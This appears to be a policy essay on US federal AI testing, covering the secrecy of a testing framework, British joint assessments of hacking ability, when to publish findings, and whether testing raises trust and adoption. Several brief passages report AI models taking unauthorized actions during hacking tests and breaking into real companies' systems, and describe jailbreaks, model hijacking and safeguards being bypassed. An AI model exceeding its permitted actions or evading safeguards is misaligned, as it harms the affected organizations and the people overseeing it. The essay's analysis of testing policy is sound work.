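The August framework for testing American models is more secret than the center's results. The White House told companies about it but had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. It was unclear whether officials had kept it private for security or to avoid outside comment.

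The framework was still unpublished when CBS News checked on September 10. That month the administration reached an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for records under the Freedom of Information Act. The Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

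Some companies know much more than others. Gioino cites a Politico report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft in late July and submitted edits. A White House official said the administration was consulting many more companies. Even so, a start-up that wasn't consulted cannot find out whether its next model would qualify for review or what officials would want from it, so it has to rely on its own guess or a lawyer's. Secrecy here gives incumbents the advantage that critics of regulation usually warn about.

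A government could keep the hacking benchmarks classified and still publish the framework's definitions, deadlines and list of responsible agencies. Telling developers which office answers their questions, for example, seems unlikely to help anyone attack a power station.

### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times the center's budget and still publishes on frontier models. It made public the unauthorized actions that American models took during its hacking tests in July 2026. In the same month, the British government moved the institute into a new office serving the prime minister. Being close to a head of government does not by itself require a testing body to stop publishing.

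In a joint assessment of Kimi K3, the two countries' testers gave the model a simulated corporate network to attack, in 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. The later steps take more work and more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed points out, so the step counts understate how far behind Kimi K3 was. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the best American models completed it six or seven times.

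The two institutes acknowledged that the simulated network had no defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The center's own report had put GLM-5.2 at 21 percent a week earlier, so differences of a few points on such tests deserve little attention.

They published the report on July 23, four days before Moonshot planned to let people download the model. Companies defending networks therefore had a few days' warning that anyone would soon be able to get a model capable of attacking small, weakly protected businesses. This warning is probably the most practical benefit of any report in the series, and it depended on publishing quickly. The GLM-5.2 assessment came a month after that model's release, when the security companies Semgrep and Graphistry had already run their own tests. eWeek's *Z.ai’s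 GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) covered those tests on June 29.

Britain does not seem to have lost access to American models by publishing its test results. OpenAI gave the British institute GPT-5.6 before launch and then included the institute's unflattering findings in its own safety report. This is evidence against the worry that developers will stop cooperating with a tester that publishes. The comparison has limits, because the institute has a large, experienced staff whose help a company may want badly enough to accept criticism. The American center has less to offer companies, though it has the support of the government's specialists.

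An American company can read British reports for free, so the federal halt in publishing hurts it less than it would if no one else were publishing. But the United States loses influence over testing methods, because companies and foreign governments will tend to adopt British methods if British testers publish theirs and American testers don't. The center already runs many of its tests on Inspect, free software from the British institute.

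### What attackers could learn

The case for secrecy is strongest for details of how to defeat a safeguard. A report that included a working jailbreak would help criminals until the developer fixed it. AI has worsened a similar problem in software. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 finding that GLM 5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks after the fixes became public but before users received them. A detailed account of a flaw in an AI model could be just as useful to an attacker with a capable model of their own.

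A score is much less useful, because knowing that a model reached step 17 of a simulated attack does not teach anyone how to carry out the steps. A criminal might use the score to choose a model, but anyone can download an open-weight model and try it. Foreign spies might infer from a high score that a restricted model such as Mythos Preview is worth stealing, but they could have guessed that from Anthropic's decision to restrict it.

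Publishing results on weapons requires more care. If a report showed that a model answers correctly about one step in making a pathogen but not another, an attacker would know where to rely on it. The center avoided this in its GLM-5.2 report. Its biology test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right, and the center kept the questions private.

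Foreign competitors can also learn from published tests. When the center published its finding that DeepSeek's models were easy to hijack, it showed Chinese developers what to fix, at American taxpayers' expense. Less than a year later, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was much harder to hijack. Nobody has shown that Z.ai was responding to the center, and any serious developer would have worked on the problem anyway. American developers get the same benefit from reports on their own products, if the center publishes them.

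### Publishing part of a result

A test is more valuable when its questions are secret and its results are public. Developers can't train on questions they haven't seen, which is why private benchmarks tend to show a larger gap than public ones. But nobody outside the center can use results that it keeps private. Hartford's complaint that outsiders cannot reproduce a private benchmark would still apply, but the center could let an independent laboratory rerun a sample, or publish old questions once it has replaced them.

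A reasonable rule would sort findings by what a reader could do with them:

- **At launch:** overall scores, the versions tested, the safeguards in place and the testers' main doubts.
- **After a repair, or by a fixed deadline:** the general nature of a security flaw and what the developer did about it.
- **Never, or only to cleared readers:** working jailbreaks, details useful for making weapons and the classified threshold for hacking ability.

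The deadline for disclosing flaws matters because a developer could otherwise keep a flaw secret by never fixing it. It would need an exception for flaws that nobody can fix quickly, but the center could still warn customers that a problem exists. Similarly, the British institute let OpenAI report the weaknesses in GPT-5.6's safeguards without revealing the techniques for getting past them.

The center already does most of this for Chinese models. Doing it for American models would not require a new law, since the companies could agree to it when they next revise their agreements with the center. OpenAI already supports publishing the government's findings. White House officials, who told the center to stop, would also have to agree.

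## Whether government testing raises adoption and trust in AI

One of the testing center's official aims is to spread AI through the American economy. The NIST slide deck *Artificial Intelligence Update* (March 2026) lists this first among the center's focus areas, ahead of tracking competition with China. The center was then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The argument that government testing helps US competitiveness has three steps: testing makes people trust AI more, people who trust AI use it more, and wider use makes the country more competitive. The effect shrinks at each step. If a good test result raised trust among 10 percent of a product's possible customers, and 20 percent of those went on to buy it, the test would have gained the product 2 percent of its possible customers.

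No study appears to have measured the center's own effect on trust, adoption or competitiveness. The available evidence comes mostly from surveys about AI in general, plus an experiment with business managers.

### Support for testing

The polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults on June 18 and 19, 2026. Its report, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), reports that 89 percent said companies should have to submit their most powerful systems to independent evaluators before deployment. The same share wanted companies to publish their safety test results. No respondents were listed as undecided, so people without a real opinion probably had to pick a side.

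Verasight asked people whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine if a model was safe, and it let them opt out. Fifty-six percent said they did not know enough about the situation, 30 percent chose the government and 14 percent chose Anthropic. The poll took place while Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline because of the Commerce Department's order, which may have affected the answers.

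In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while 9 percent preferred faster development (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Yet 79 percent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. When Gallup asked who should test AI systems before release, allowing more than one answer, 72 percent chose independent experts, 48 percent the government and 37 percent the companies themselves.

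Groups that campaign for stricter rules have found similar majorities. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) covers a May poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, in which 71 percent preferred mandatory testing and 17 percent preferred voluntary testing by companies. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports the institute's June poll of 1,007 likely voters, in which 78 percent chose mandatory safety standards and 8 percent chose no regulation. Advocacy groups choose their own wording, but Gallup's result is close to theirs, so the wording probably explains little of the support.

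All of these polls measure demand for a policy, and people can support testing without using the results in their own decisions. The Gallup survey also suggests that the people who want rules are harder to win over. Among those who would keep the rules, 30 percent trusted AI at least somewhat to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 56 percent of those who preferred speed. There are therefore many doubters whom testing might reassure, but some may object to AI for reasons that no test would address, such as job losses.

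### Whether a test makes people trust a product

The best statistical support for a link between oversight and trust comes from a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG between November 2024 and January 2025. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), which presents the results, reports that people who thought the rules on AI were adequate tended to trust AI (a correlation of 0.67) and to use it (0.45). The researchers conclude that effective regulation is important for adoption.

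Squaring the correlations shows that opinions about regulation are associated with about 45 percent of the variation in trust but only about 20 percent of the variation in use. Even if better rules raised trust, much of that gain might not lead to more use.

The correlation is also weak evidence that better rules raise trust. The researchers measured the adequacy of regulation with four statements, one of which was that there are enough safeguards "to make me feel comfortable" with the use of AI. Someone who trusts AI will agree with that almost automatically. And 83 percent of the people surveyed were unaware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country, so most were not judging rules they knew. Large majorities in China and India thought the safeguards were adequate, although China requires security assessments of public AI services and India had no comparable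 law. It seems likely that many people who already liked AI assumed that someone was regulating it.

An American government test would also have to overcome distrust of the government. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, 67 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). About six in ten lacked confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Democrats are now more skeptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, a reversal that suggests people's answers depend partly on who is president. If so, moving the testing center closer to the White House could make its results less convincing to about half the country.

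People may still trust a measurement laboratory more than the government in general. A fairly cheap experiment could test this. Researchers could show several thousand people the same AI medical assistant and tell one random group that a federal laboratory had tested it, a second that independent experts had, and a third nothing about testing. They could then compare how much each group trusted the assistant and how many in each chose to use it. A fourth group should see a federal report that lists some faults, because honest testing will find some.

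A good tester will sometimes lower trust. The British institute got around GPT-5.6's safeguards against hacking in every round of its tests, and a customer who read that could reasonably become more cautious. The incidents of summer 2026, when models broke into real companies' systems during security tests, are also unlikely to have reassured many people. Testing is useful to buyers if it raises trust in the better products and lowers it in the worse ones, which might leave average trust in AI unchanged.

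### Growth in use despite low trust

AI use has grown quickly without much trust. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49 percent of American adults used chatbots in early 2026, compared with 33 percent in 2024, though Pew changed its question between the two surveys. Meanwhile, Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31 percent in 2025 to 27 percent in 2026, and the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 percent. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describes rising use and worsening views.

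The argument that testing would raise adoption by building trust fits young adults especially poorly, because many use AI despite their doubts about it. Pew found that adults under 50 were about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, yet those under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society. Gallup found that trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 30 to 20 percent in one year among adults under 30. In an early 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), even heavy users of AI were more likely to view it negatively (34 percent) than positively (23 percent).

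Heavy users were still less negative than people who did not use AI, and Vigers and Lall report that trust was higher among users than in the population as a whole. These findings could mean that trust leads to use, but they fit equally well if people start using AI because a colleague or employer suggests it, then come to trust it because it works. In that case, a free trial might increase adoption more than a government report would.

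Supporters of testing can reply that a chatbot user risks very little. Someone who asks for a recipe can see whether the answer makes sense, but a hospital that lets a model change prescriptions could seriously hurt a patient before anyone noticed. Buyers with more at stake might therefore wait for outside evidence, even though ordinary users don't.

Business use is partly consistent with this reply. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a Census Bureau survey, reports that 52 percent of companies that use AI use it in sales and marketing, while production, distribution and sourcing are among the least common uses. Most of these companies use AI in three or fewer parts of the business. Caution could explain this pattern, but so could the limits of chatbots, which are good at writing advertisements but can't do physical work.

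Other evidence counts against the reply. At least half of very large financial companies already use AI, compared with 18 percent of all businesses, even though mistakes with other people's money are expensive. A fifth of American adults told Pew they used chatbots for medical advice. But people can ignore a chatbot's medical advice, so the reply remains plausible for systems that act without anyone checking them first. A survey of reluctant buyers would be most useful for those systems.

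### Why companies stay away from AI

The Census Bureau asks American businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share that do at between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026. That winter, the bureau added questions about why companies were not using AI. The most detailed public breakdown covers North Carolina, which Smith (2026) describes in *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* as close to the national pattern. The table combines Smith's figures with a figure on immature technology from the North Carolina Department of Commerce (2026). It covers businesses with no plans to use AI in the next six months, and each business could give several reasons.

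| Reason for not planning to use AI | Share | Whether a published government test could help |
|---|---|---|
| It does not apply to the business | 63% | Seldom, unless the test covers similar work |
| Lack of knowledge | 22% | Somewhat, if the report is easy to understand |
| Privacy or security | 22% | Yes for weaknesses in the model, less for how a supplier stores data |
| The technology is not mature enough | 13% | Yes, if the test measures reliability |
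| Too expensive | 7% | No |
| Lack of skilled staff | 6% | No |

These companies cite privacy or security about three times as often as cost, which helps the case for testing. But if a credible test persuaded a fifth of the businesses that named privacy or security, and half of those had some other reason to stay away, only about two businesses in every hundred would change their plans. Also, only some of the center's tests are relevant to these concerns. Its work on agent hijacking is relevant to a company that fears an AI assistant will leak customer records, but its tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon are not.

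Only about 10 percent of the businesses that the Census Bureau contacted for the supplement responded, although that was still around 117,000 businesses. These figures also count each business once, regardless of size. Weighting by number of employees raises the national rate of use from 18 to 32 percent, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. The Federal Reserve (2026) cites a different survey in which companies that had adopted AI accounted for about 78 percent of employment. So most of the businesses that say AI does not apply to them are probably small, and many of the large ones that might read a technical report already use AI and are deciding whether to trust it with more tasks.

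Surveys of other groups suggest different obstacles. In a 2025 survey by the nonprofit ICIC, almost three-quarters of small business owners who did not use AI said the reason was that they didn't know enough about new digital tools. Owners also worried about keeping sensitive data safe when using AI, a problem that training might solve better than testing. *Why your employees aren't using AI* (Jones, 2026) reports Gallup data showing that nearly half of workers who do not use AI have ethical objections or concerns about privacy and security, though testing could address only the privacy and security concerns.

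European companies seem to run into trouble after they start using AI. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) summarizes a euro area study that found AI was already widespread but few companies had built it deeply into their work. Skills came near the bottom of the North Carolina list, probably because a company with no plans for AI has not yet tried to hire anyone to run it. If a test persuaded such a company to start using AI, it might then face the skills shortages seen in Europe.

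### The experiment with managers

Surveys can't show whether government involvement causes a company to buy more AI or less. An experiment conducted in August 2019 comes closer. Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, studied 1,245 American managers in healthcare, transportation and retail, all at businesses with at least 50 employees. Every manager read that early adopters of AI were starting to see benefits. A control group then read a general paragraph about business strategy, bias and safety. Each of the others read about one of four kinds of regulation:

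- the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a proposed federal law that would make companies disclose how their AI systems worked and what effects they had
- the approach of the federal agency that regulated the manager's own industry
- existing laws on negligence, employment and civil rights
- California's new privacy law

The researchers asked the managers how many business processes they would use AI in the following year, from zero to ten or more. The average answer was 3.4. Reading about the proposed federal law lowered that average by 0.55, or about 16 percent. Reading about the industry's own regulator caused no statistically significant drop.

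Critics of regulation can fairly cite the 16 percent drop, which was larger among small companies, as the critics would expect. But managers who read only about existing laws cut their plans at least as much as those who read about the proposed one. They were reacting to legal risks their companies already faced, which blocking a new law would not remove. None of the messages significantly reduced the total amount managers planned to spend on AI. Reading about regulation, particularly the proposed federal law, led them to shift some of the budget from training staff and buying software to strategy.

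To measure the effect of industry rules, the researchers combined nearly opposite messages. Healthcare managers read that the Food and Drug Administration wanted to examine AI products before companies could sell them, while transportation managers read that their regulator wanted to remove unnecessary barriers. When the researchers looked at each industry separately, information about regulation reduced planned adoption in healthcare and retail but not in transportation. The study therefore does not show that managers support specialist agencies or that buyers welcome approval before sale.

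The study also provides little evidence about the center, because no manager read that a government laboratory had tested a product the company might buy. The managers read mostly about duties and legal risks that their own companies might face. The center's voluntary agreements put the work on the developer, so testing a model creates no paperwork for a hospital that buys it.

*Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), the later journal version, reports the same trade-off. Managers who read about regulation took safety, privacy and bias more seriously but planned to adopt less AI. In Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, the researchers suggest that outside examinations of AI products could reduce managers' uncertainty. Supporters of public testing have this mechanism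 in mind, but the experiment did not test it.

The researchers measured managers' intentions, and companies were once poor at predicting their own use of AI. TechInformed (2026) describes a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that compares businesses' forecasts of their AI use with their actual use six months later. Forecasts from the third quarter of 2023 implied that the share of businesses using AI would rise by more than 25 percent, but it rose by 14 percent. By the end of 2025, the forecasts were accurate. Managers in 2019 knew much less about AI than businesses did in 2023 or 2025, so repeating the experiment today, with a message about a tested product, would be more useful than further analysis of the original.

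### What buyers can do with a test result

It is unclear how often federal agencies, banks, insurers or hospitals consult the center's results before buying AI. The center has published very little about American models, so most buyers have had little to consult. Federal agencies have the best access because the center can share unpublished findings within the government.

The other buyers would need different things from a report. A bank whose AI assistant reads customers' emails would want to know how easy the assistant is to hijack. The center measures this, but the bank would still have to test the assistant with its own software. A hospital would need to know whether a model will miss a tumor, and a hacking score is almost no help with that. An insurer that covers AI losses has to estimate how often failures will happen and how much they will cost, and a laboratory test can't provide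 either estimate.

The secret reviews under Executive Order 14409 help buyers even less, because a customer can learn at most that a developer took part. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* (2026), an advice article for heads of corporate technology, predicts that some customers will have more confidence in a supplier that accepts government review and that others will be frustrated. It gives no data for either prediction. It recommends that contracts specify who bears the cost if a review delays a model.

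### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

A newer NIST program is closer to what these buyers need. In July 2026, NIST (2026) announced the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which its Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs separately from the center. Anyone who accepts the program's rules can ask to take part by supplying data or submitting a model.

A hospital group, for example, could give NIST several thousand X-rays that its doctors have labeled, and define a task such as identifying fractures. NIST would keep the images on a closed system, run leading models on them and score the answers. The hospital group would learn which model did best on its own patients' X-rays. Developers would see how their models compared with competitors' models, but they could not train on the images because they would never see them. NIST plans to publish a leaderboard that shows the data, task, model, score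 and margin of uncertainty.

The program is still tiny. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) says it started with three tests and results from a single model. The tests involve images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST wants to expand to hundreds of tests over four phases but gives no dates and says the pace depends on its capacity and on how many organizations take part. It will accept very few new tests in the first phase and will choose data providers partly by how easy their tests are to add, so a hospital with messy records could wait a long time.

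AITE measures how well a model does a job, not whether it could help an attacker, and NIST states that naming a product does not mean endorsing it. Even so, AITE might persuade more businesses to use AI than the center's security tests do. Most of the North Carolina businesses with no plans to use AI thought it did not apply to them, and a good score on work like theirs would be direct evidence that it does. A bad score could save a company from an expensive mistake.

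A test result from one hospital may not hold at another with older scanners or different patients. NIST has therefore drafted a method for organizations to design their own evaluations, which *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (ANSI, 2026) describes as having four stages. A large bank could use the method without waiting for a place in AITE, but a small clinic probably lacks the staff and would benefit more from someone else's published result.

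AITE could also supply some of the missing evidence about testing and adoption. NIST could ask each data provider before the test which model it expected to choose, and a year later what it bought and why. NIST would learn more about how buyers use government tests from even 30 such answers than from another national poll on whether people want them.

### From adoption to competitiveness

If competitiveness means how widely American organizations use AI, wider adoption increases it by definition. The claim that adoption increases competitiveness needs evidence if competitiveness means technical lead or sales abroad, or if the real concern is whether AI makes businesses more productive.

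*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that companies that use AI more broadly also perform better commercially. AI may have helped them, but successful companies also have more money to spend on new technology. According to the study that Cyprus Mail summarizes, the effect on productivity is uncertain and will depend on how quickly and extensively companies expand their use of AI.

Adoption can support the technical lead because customers' payments help developers train their next models, but only if the customers buy American models. A company that read the center's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro and moved its routine work to that model to save money would raise American adoption of AI while reducing American AI sales. An honest tester will sometimes cause this, and the switch may make the company more competitive in its own industry.

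For exports, foreign customers' trust matters most, and they have little reason to prefer an American government test to one by their own government. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 76 percent of people wanted international laws and regulation of AI, a larger share than supported any other form of oversight. The center's joint assessments with Britain may therefore persuade more foreign buyers than anything it publishes alone. The two institutes could check this by asking ministries and companies in a few export markets whether they had read the joint reports and whether a second government's name on them made any difference.

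## What public testing and approval did in other industries

The government's AI testing center (CAISI) has a short record, and much of it is secret. Other federal programs have tested, rated or approved products for decades, and researchers have tried to measure the effects. Supporters of public testing can cite NIST's work on face recognition and encryption, critics of regulation can cite the approval of medical devices, and both can cite crash ratings for cars.

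### Face recognition

Any company in the world that makes face recognition software can have NIST test it for free. The developer sends a compiled program, which NIST can run without seeing how it works, and this protects trade secrets. NIST runs all the programs on the same photographs, which it does not share, and publishes each developer's error rates. Taking part is voluntary, and a company that scores poorly can keep selling its product.

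*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) reports NIST's tests of 127 face recognition prototypes from 39 companies and one university. In one test, a program received a police photograph and had to find the same person in a database of 1.6 million people. NIST had set the same task in 2013, when only 16 organizations submitted programs.

| How often the best program failed | 2013 | 2018 | Improvement |
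|---|---|---|---|
| Right person not among its top 20 candidates | 2.9% | 0.15% | About 20 times |
| Right person not its top candidate | 4.1% | 0.23% | About 18 times |
| Right person missed when the program could raise few false alarms | 9.7% | 1.6% | About 6 times |

NIST announced that the software had become 20 times better, which is true on the easiest measure. The strictest measure matters more to an office that checks thousands of driver's license photographs a day, because its staff cannot review 20 candidates for each one.

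NIST's testers believe that their regular public tests have improved facial recognition. But Grother and colleagues attribute the gains since 2013 to neural networks, which replaced older methods across the industry. NIST had also tested the software in 2010, and by 2013 the leading developer had reduced its misses by only about 30 percent, while its active competitors had reduced theirs by about 10 percent. Progress was much faster after 2013, but NIST tested in both periods, so the tests cannot explain the difference. They may have helped developers see sooner that neural networks worked, since NIST gave them technical feedback after each round. To measure that effect, someone would need to compare facial recognition with a similar industry that had no public test.

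The rankings were probably more useful to buyers. In some tests, error rates ranged from a few tenths of a percent to more than 50 percent, so a police department that chose badly could end up with nearly useless software. Grother and colleagues advised customers to check whether their software predated the 2018 prototypes and to ask suppliers about newer versions. Route Fifty's *Facial recognition shows big improvements* (2018) relayed similar advice that organizations should consider an upgrade or reopen their contracts to competitors. It is unclear how many did. NIST also tested prototypes from research laboratories, so the version with the best score might not have been for sale.

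An open test does not necessarily favor American companies. NEC of Japan had the best results in 2013. In 2018 Microsoft led on the two easier measures, but Yitu, a Chinese company, led on the strictest. Foreign buyers have more reason to trust a ranking that American companies do not always lead, though those companies might prefer that their government not publish it.

### The Advanced Encryption Standard

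Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. DES, the 1977 federal standard, allowed about 72 quadrillion possible keys. By 1999 that was too few, and a team using almost 100,000 personal computers found the right key in 22 hours and 15 minutes. *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996‐2017* (Leech, Ferris and Scott, 2018) describes how NIST replaced DES.

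In 1997, NIST announced a worldwide competition for encryption methods that anyone could inspect and use without paying royalties. Of the 21 entries, 15 met the basic requirements. NIST invited everyone, including competing entrants, to try to break those 15, held public conferences in California and Rome, and cut the list to five. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael, the work of two Belgian researchers, over finalists that included entries from the American companies IBM and RSA. Three of the other finalists had a larger margin of security, but Rijndael was fast and ran well on many kinds of equipment.

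This openness avoided the distrust that DES had never overcome. The National Security Agency (NSA) had reportedly made unexplained changes to DES, and many companies suspected that it had hidden a weakness. With Rijndael, outsiders could examine the whole design. Choosing a foreign winner also made the standard easier to accept abroad.

Leech and colleagues estimated the standard's value by asking organizations what they would have had to spend without it. The researchers assumed that industries would otherwise have used several incompatible methods until about 2005, then started to settle on something like Camellia, a Japanese alternative. Only 74 of the 169 survey responses contained enough numbers to calculate a benefit. The researchers used those 74 to estimate the benefits to the other 95 respondents, and then to seven large sectors of the economy.

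| Whose benefits | Estimated value in 2017 | Benefit for each dollar NIST spent |
|---|---|---|
| The 74 respondents with usable figures | About $3.6 billion | $29 |
| All 169 respondents | $8.9 billion | $70 |
| Seven sectors of the economy | $250.6 billion | $1,976 |

The values include interest at 7 percent a year, and on the same basis the program cost NIST about $127 million.

The largest estimate depends heavily on 13 health care respondents. For each sector, Leech and colleagues divided the respondents' benefits by their share of the sector's employees. The 13 in health care estimated their benefits at $555 million and employed less than half a percent of the sector's workforce, so this method gave a benefit of $124 billion for the whole sector, half the total for all seven sectors. If those respondents relied on encryption more than the average clinic or nursing home, the total is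 far too high.

The estimate of $29 per dollar is more reliable, but it still depends on respondents' guesses about what would have happened without the program, in a survey that NIST paid for. Only 19 percent thought industry was likely to have agreed on an alternative, and respondents could also have been wrong about how quickly it would have done so. But even if they overstated their savings tenfold, the benefits would still be almost three times the cost. The program very probably paid for itself, though the $250 billion figure is an estimate rather than a measurement.

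The benefits came slowly. Private companies in the survey first used the standard in their data centers in 2010 on average, nine years after NIST published it. Only federal agencies had to use NIST-approved encryption. Companies that wanted to sell encryption products to those agencies needed an accredited laboratory to test them, and testing typically cost $50,000 to $100,000 per certificate.

The program cost about $2.6 million a year, roughly a quarter of the AI center's budget. It is good evidence that an office as small as the center can matter to a huge industry, because millions of people can use a good standard without further spending by the small team that produced it.

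### Crash ratings

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began rating cars through its New Car Assessment Program in 1978. Its staff choose new cars that they expect to sell well or that have changed significantly, crash them with dummies inside, and use the readings to give each car one to five stars. Until the mid-2000s, the program's crash tests were five miles per hour faster than the corresponding legal tests, to make differences between cars easier to see. Carmakers certify for themselves that their cars meet the separate legal minimum, so a car with one star can go on sale without government approval.

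GAO's *Opportunities Exist to Enhance NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program* (2005), a report by Congress's auditors, found that average safety ratings had risen considerably since the program began, and concluded that the program had encouraged carmakers to build safer cars. By 2004, though, most cars had four or five stars, so the ratings gave carmakers little reason to improve further and buyers little help choosing between cars. Consumer Federation of America's *Celebrating the 40th Anniversary of NHTSA’s New Car Assessment Program* (2019) also credits the published results with getting carmakers to compete on safety, but complains of "starflation", meaning that too many cars receive high ratings.

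The auditors compared scores over time and interviewed experts. They had no group of unrated cars for comparison, so they could not show how much of the improvement came from the ratings. Deaths fell from 1.75 to 1.48 per 100 million miles between 1993 and 2003, but the Transportation Department attributed part of the drop to seat belts, less drunk driving and the mandatory standards.

Scores may also have risen partly because manufacturers designed cars for the test. *A Market Systems Analysis of the U.S. Sport Utility Vehicle Market* notes that the frontal test is run at 35 miles per hour, while about 98 percent of frontal crashes in the United States happen at lower speeds. It cites an earlier simulation in which designing for a slower test could have reduced serious injuries on real roads. If that is right, a carmaker could earn another star while making its cars slightly less safe in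 the slower crashes that are most common.

The clearest evidence about buyers comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a nonprofit funded by insurers. In August 2012 the institute gave the Volvo S60 a good rating in a new crash test. *Survey of Volvo dealers about effects of small overlap frontal crash test* reports that S60 sales rose 41 percent from the week before the announcement to the week after, among dealers who gave figures. Sales of all Volvos rose 18 percent. The next year the institute surveyed Subaru dealers, who had a car with a good rating, and Jeep dealers, who had one with a poor rating. Cicchino (2013), in *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales*, found that the good rating helped Subaru's sales but the poor one had little effect on Jeep's.

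A week of sales is very little evidence. Volvo may have been advertising more, and dealers with strong sales may have been more willing to share their figures. Still, the surveys suggest that buyers can respond to a simple independent rating. Because the institute is private, they do not show that the government has to produce the rating.

### Medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Makers of Class I devices generally only have to register. Class II makers usually have to show that their device is equivalent to one already on sale, and Class III makers generally need clinical evidence and full approval. Makower and colleagues surveyed 204 mostly young companies in 2010 and put the average cost at $24 million for Class II and $75 million for Class III.

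The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device to a lower class. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied 12 types that moved from Class III to II, such as soft contact lenses, and 56 that moved from Class II to I, such as ventilator tubing. He compared each with similar devices whose class did not change. For example, if annual patents rose by 20 for a type after it moved and by 5 for the similar devices, the estimated effect would be 15 more patents a year.

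| Outcome | Class III to II | Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Up at least 140% | Up 62%, but uncertain |
| New companies entering | Up 600%, by applications to the FDA | Up 72%, by patents |
| Prices of procedures using the devices | Little change | Down 32% |
| Safety | No clear change, but a possible rise in hospitalizations | Hospitalizations down 61–71% |

Small and inexperienced companies gained the most when the FDA moved medical devices from Class III to the less strictly regulated Class II. The companies with the least experience of FDA delays submitted about 850 percent more new devices after the change, compared with 50 percent more for the most experienced. This supports the argument that approval rules protect incumbents.

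The large percentage increases start from small bases. A 600 percent increase in new companies meant a rise from about one per device type every ten years to about seven. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, Fiedler reported an earlier version's results as 15 more patents a year for each device type that moved from Class III to Class II, from a base of eight. He described the safety results for these devices as mixed and noisy. The price result is also uncertain. Rogers used a language model to match devices to medical procedures, and when he used matches by human experts instead, the estimated price drop was only about 13 percent.

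Rogers attributes the safety gains after devices moved to Class I to the threat of lawsuits. Companies had been able to defend themselves in court by pointing to their compliance with Class II rules, and they had more to fear from lawsuits once they lost that defense. Large companies, which can't easily escape damages through bankruptcy, improved safety more than small ones. Safety did not change after a 2015 round of deregulation, when companies had already lost the legal protection. Rogers's findings therefore support relying on liability instead of AI testing, but only if victims can sue. Chilson and Smith's proposal to limit developers' liability would weaken the threat of lawsuits that seems to have made the devices safer.

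The main weakness is that the FDA chose to move devices that it already considered relatively safe. The results are therefore weak evidence about loosening the rules for a typical device, and even weaker for a new technology. Rogers found that younger device types fared worse. He estimated that moving a type from Class III to II made injuries more serious unless the type had existed for at least about 30 years. For moves from Class II to I, the threshold was 63 years.

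Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first high-risk medical device of a new kind spent 34 percent (about 7.2 months) longer in approval than later ones. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* explains that Stern separated uncertainty about the technology from uncertainty about what an application had to contain. The technology's novelty made little difference to approval times, but approval became faster after the FDA published objective guidelines. The comparison is imperfect because a first product and its successors come from different companies, and the first company may have submitted weaker evidence.

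We know less about how much such delays reduce innovation. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* notes that the evidence from Europe came largely from companies' own reports until two recent papers. One of them models how a long review uses up part of a patent's life, because the patent's term starts when the company files for it. AI developers have a different problem because their products age quickly. An AI model might be out of date after a seven-month wait that a device with ten years of sales can survive.

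### Which program federal AI testing resembles

No single program matches federal AI testing, because the government tests AI in several ways.

| Program | Who decides whether a product takes part | Can a bad result block a sale? | Closest match in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition tests | The developer | No | The center's tests under voluntary agreements |
| Encryption standard | The company using it, unless it sells to federal agencies | Only to federal agencies | The center's work on guidelines and voluntary standards |
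| Crash ratings | The government | No | The center's reports on Chinese open-weight models |
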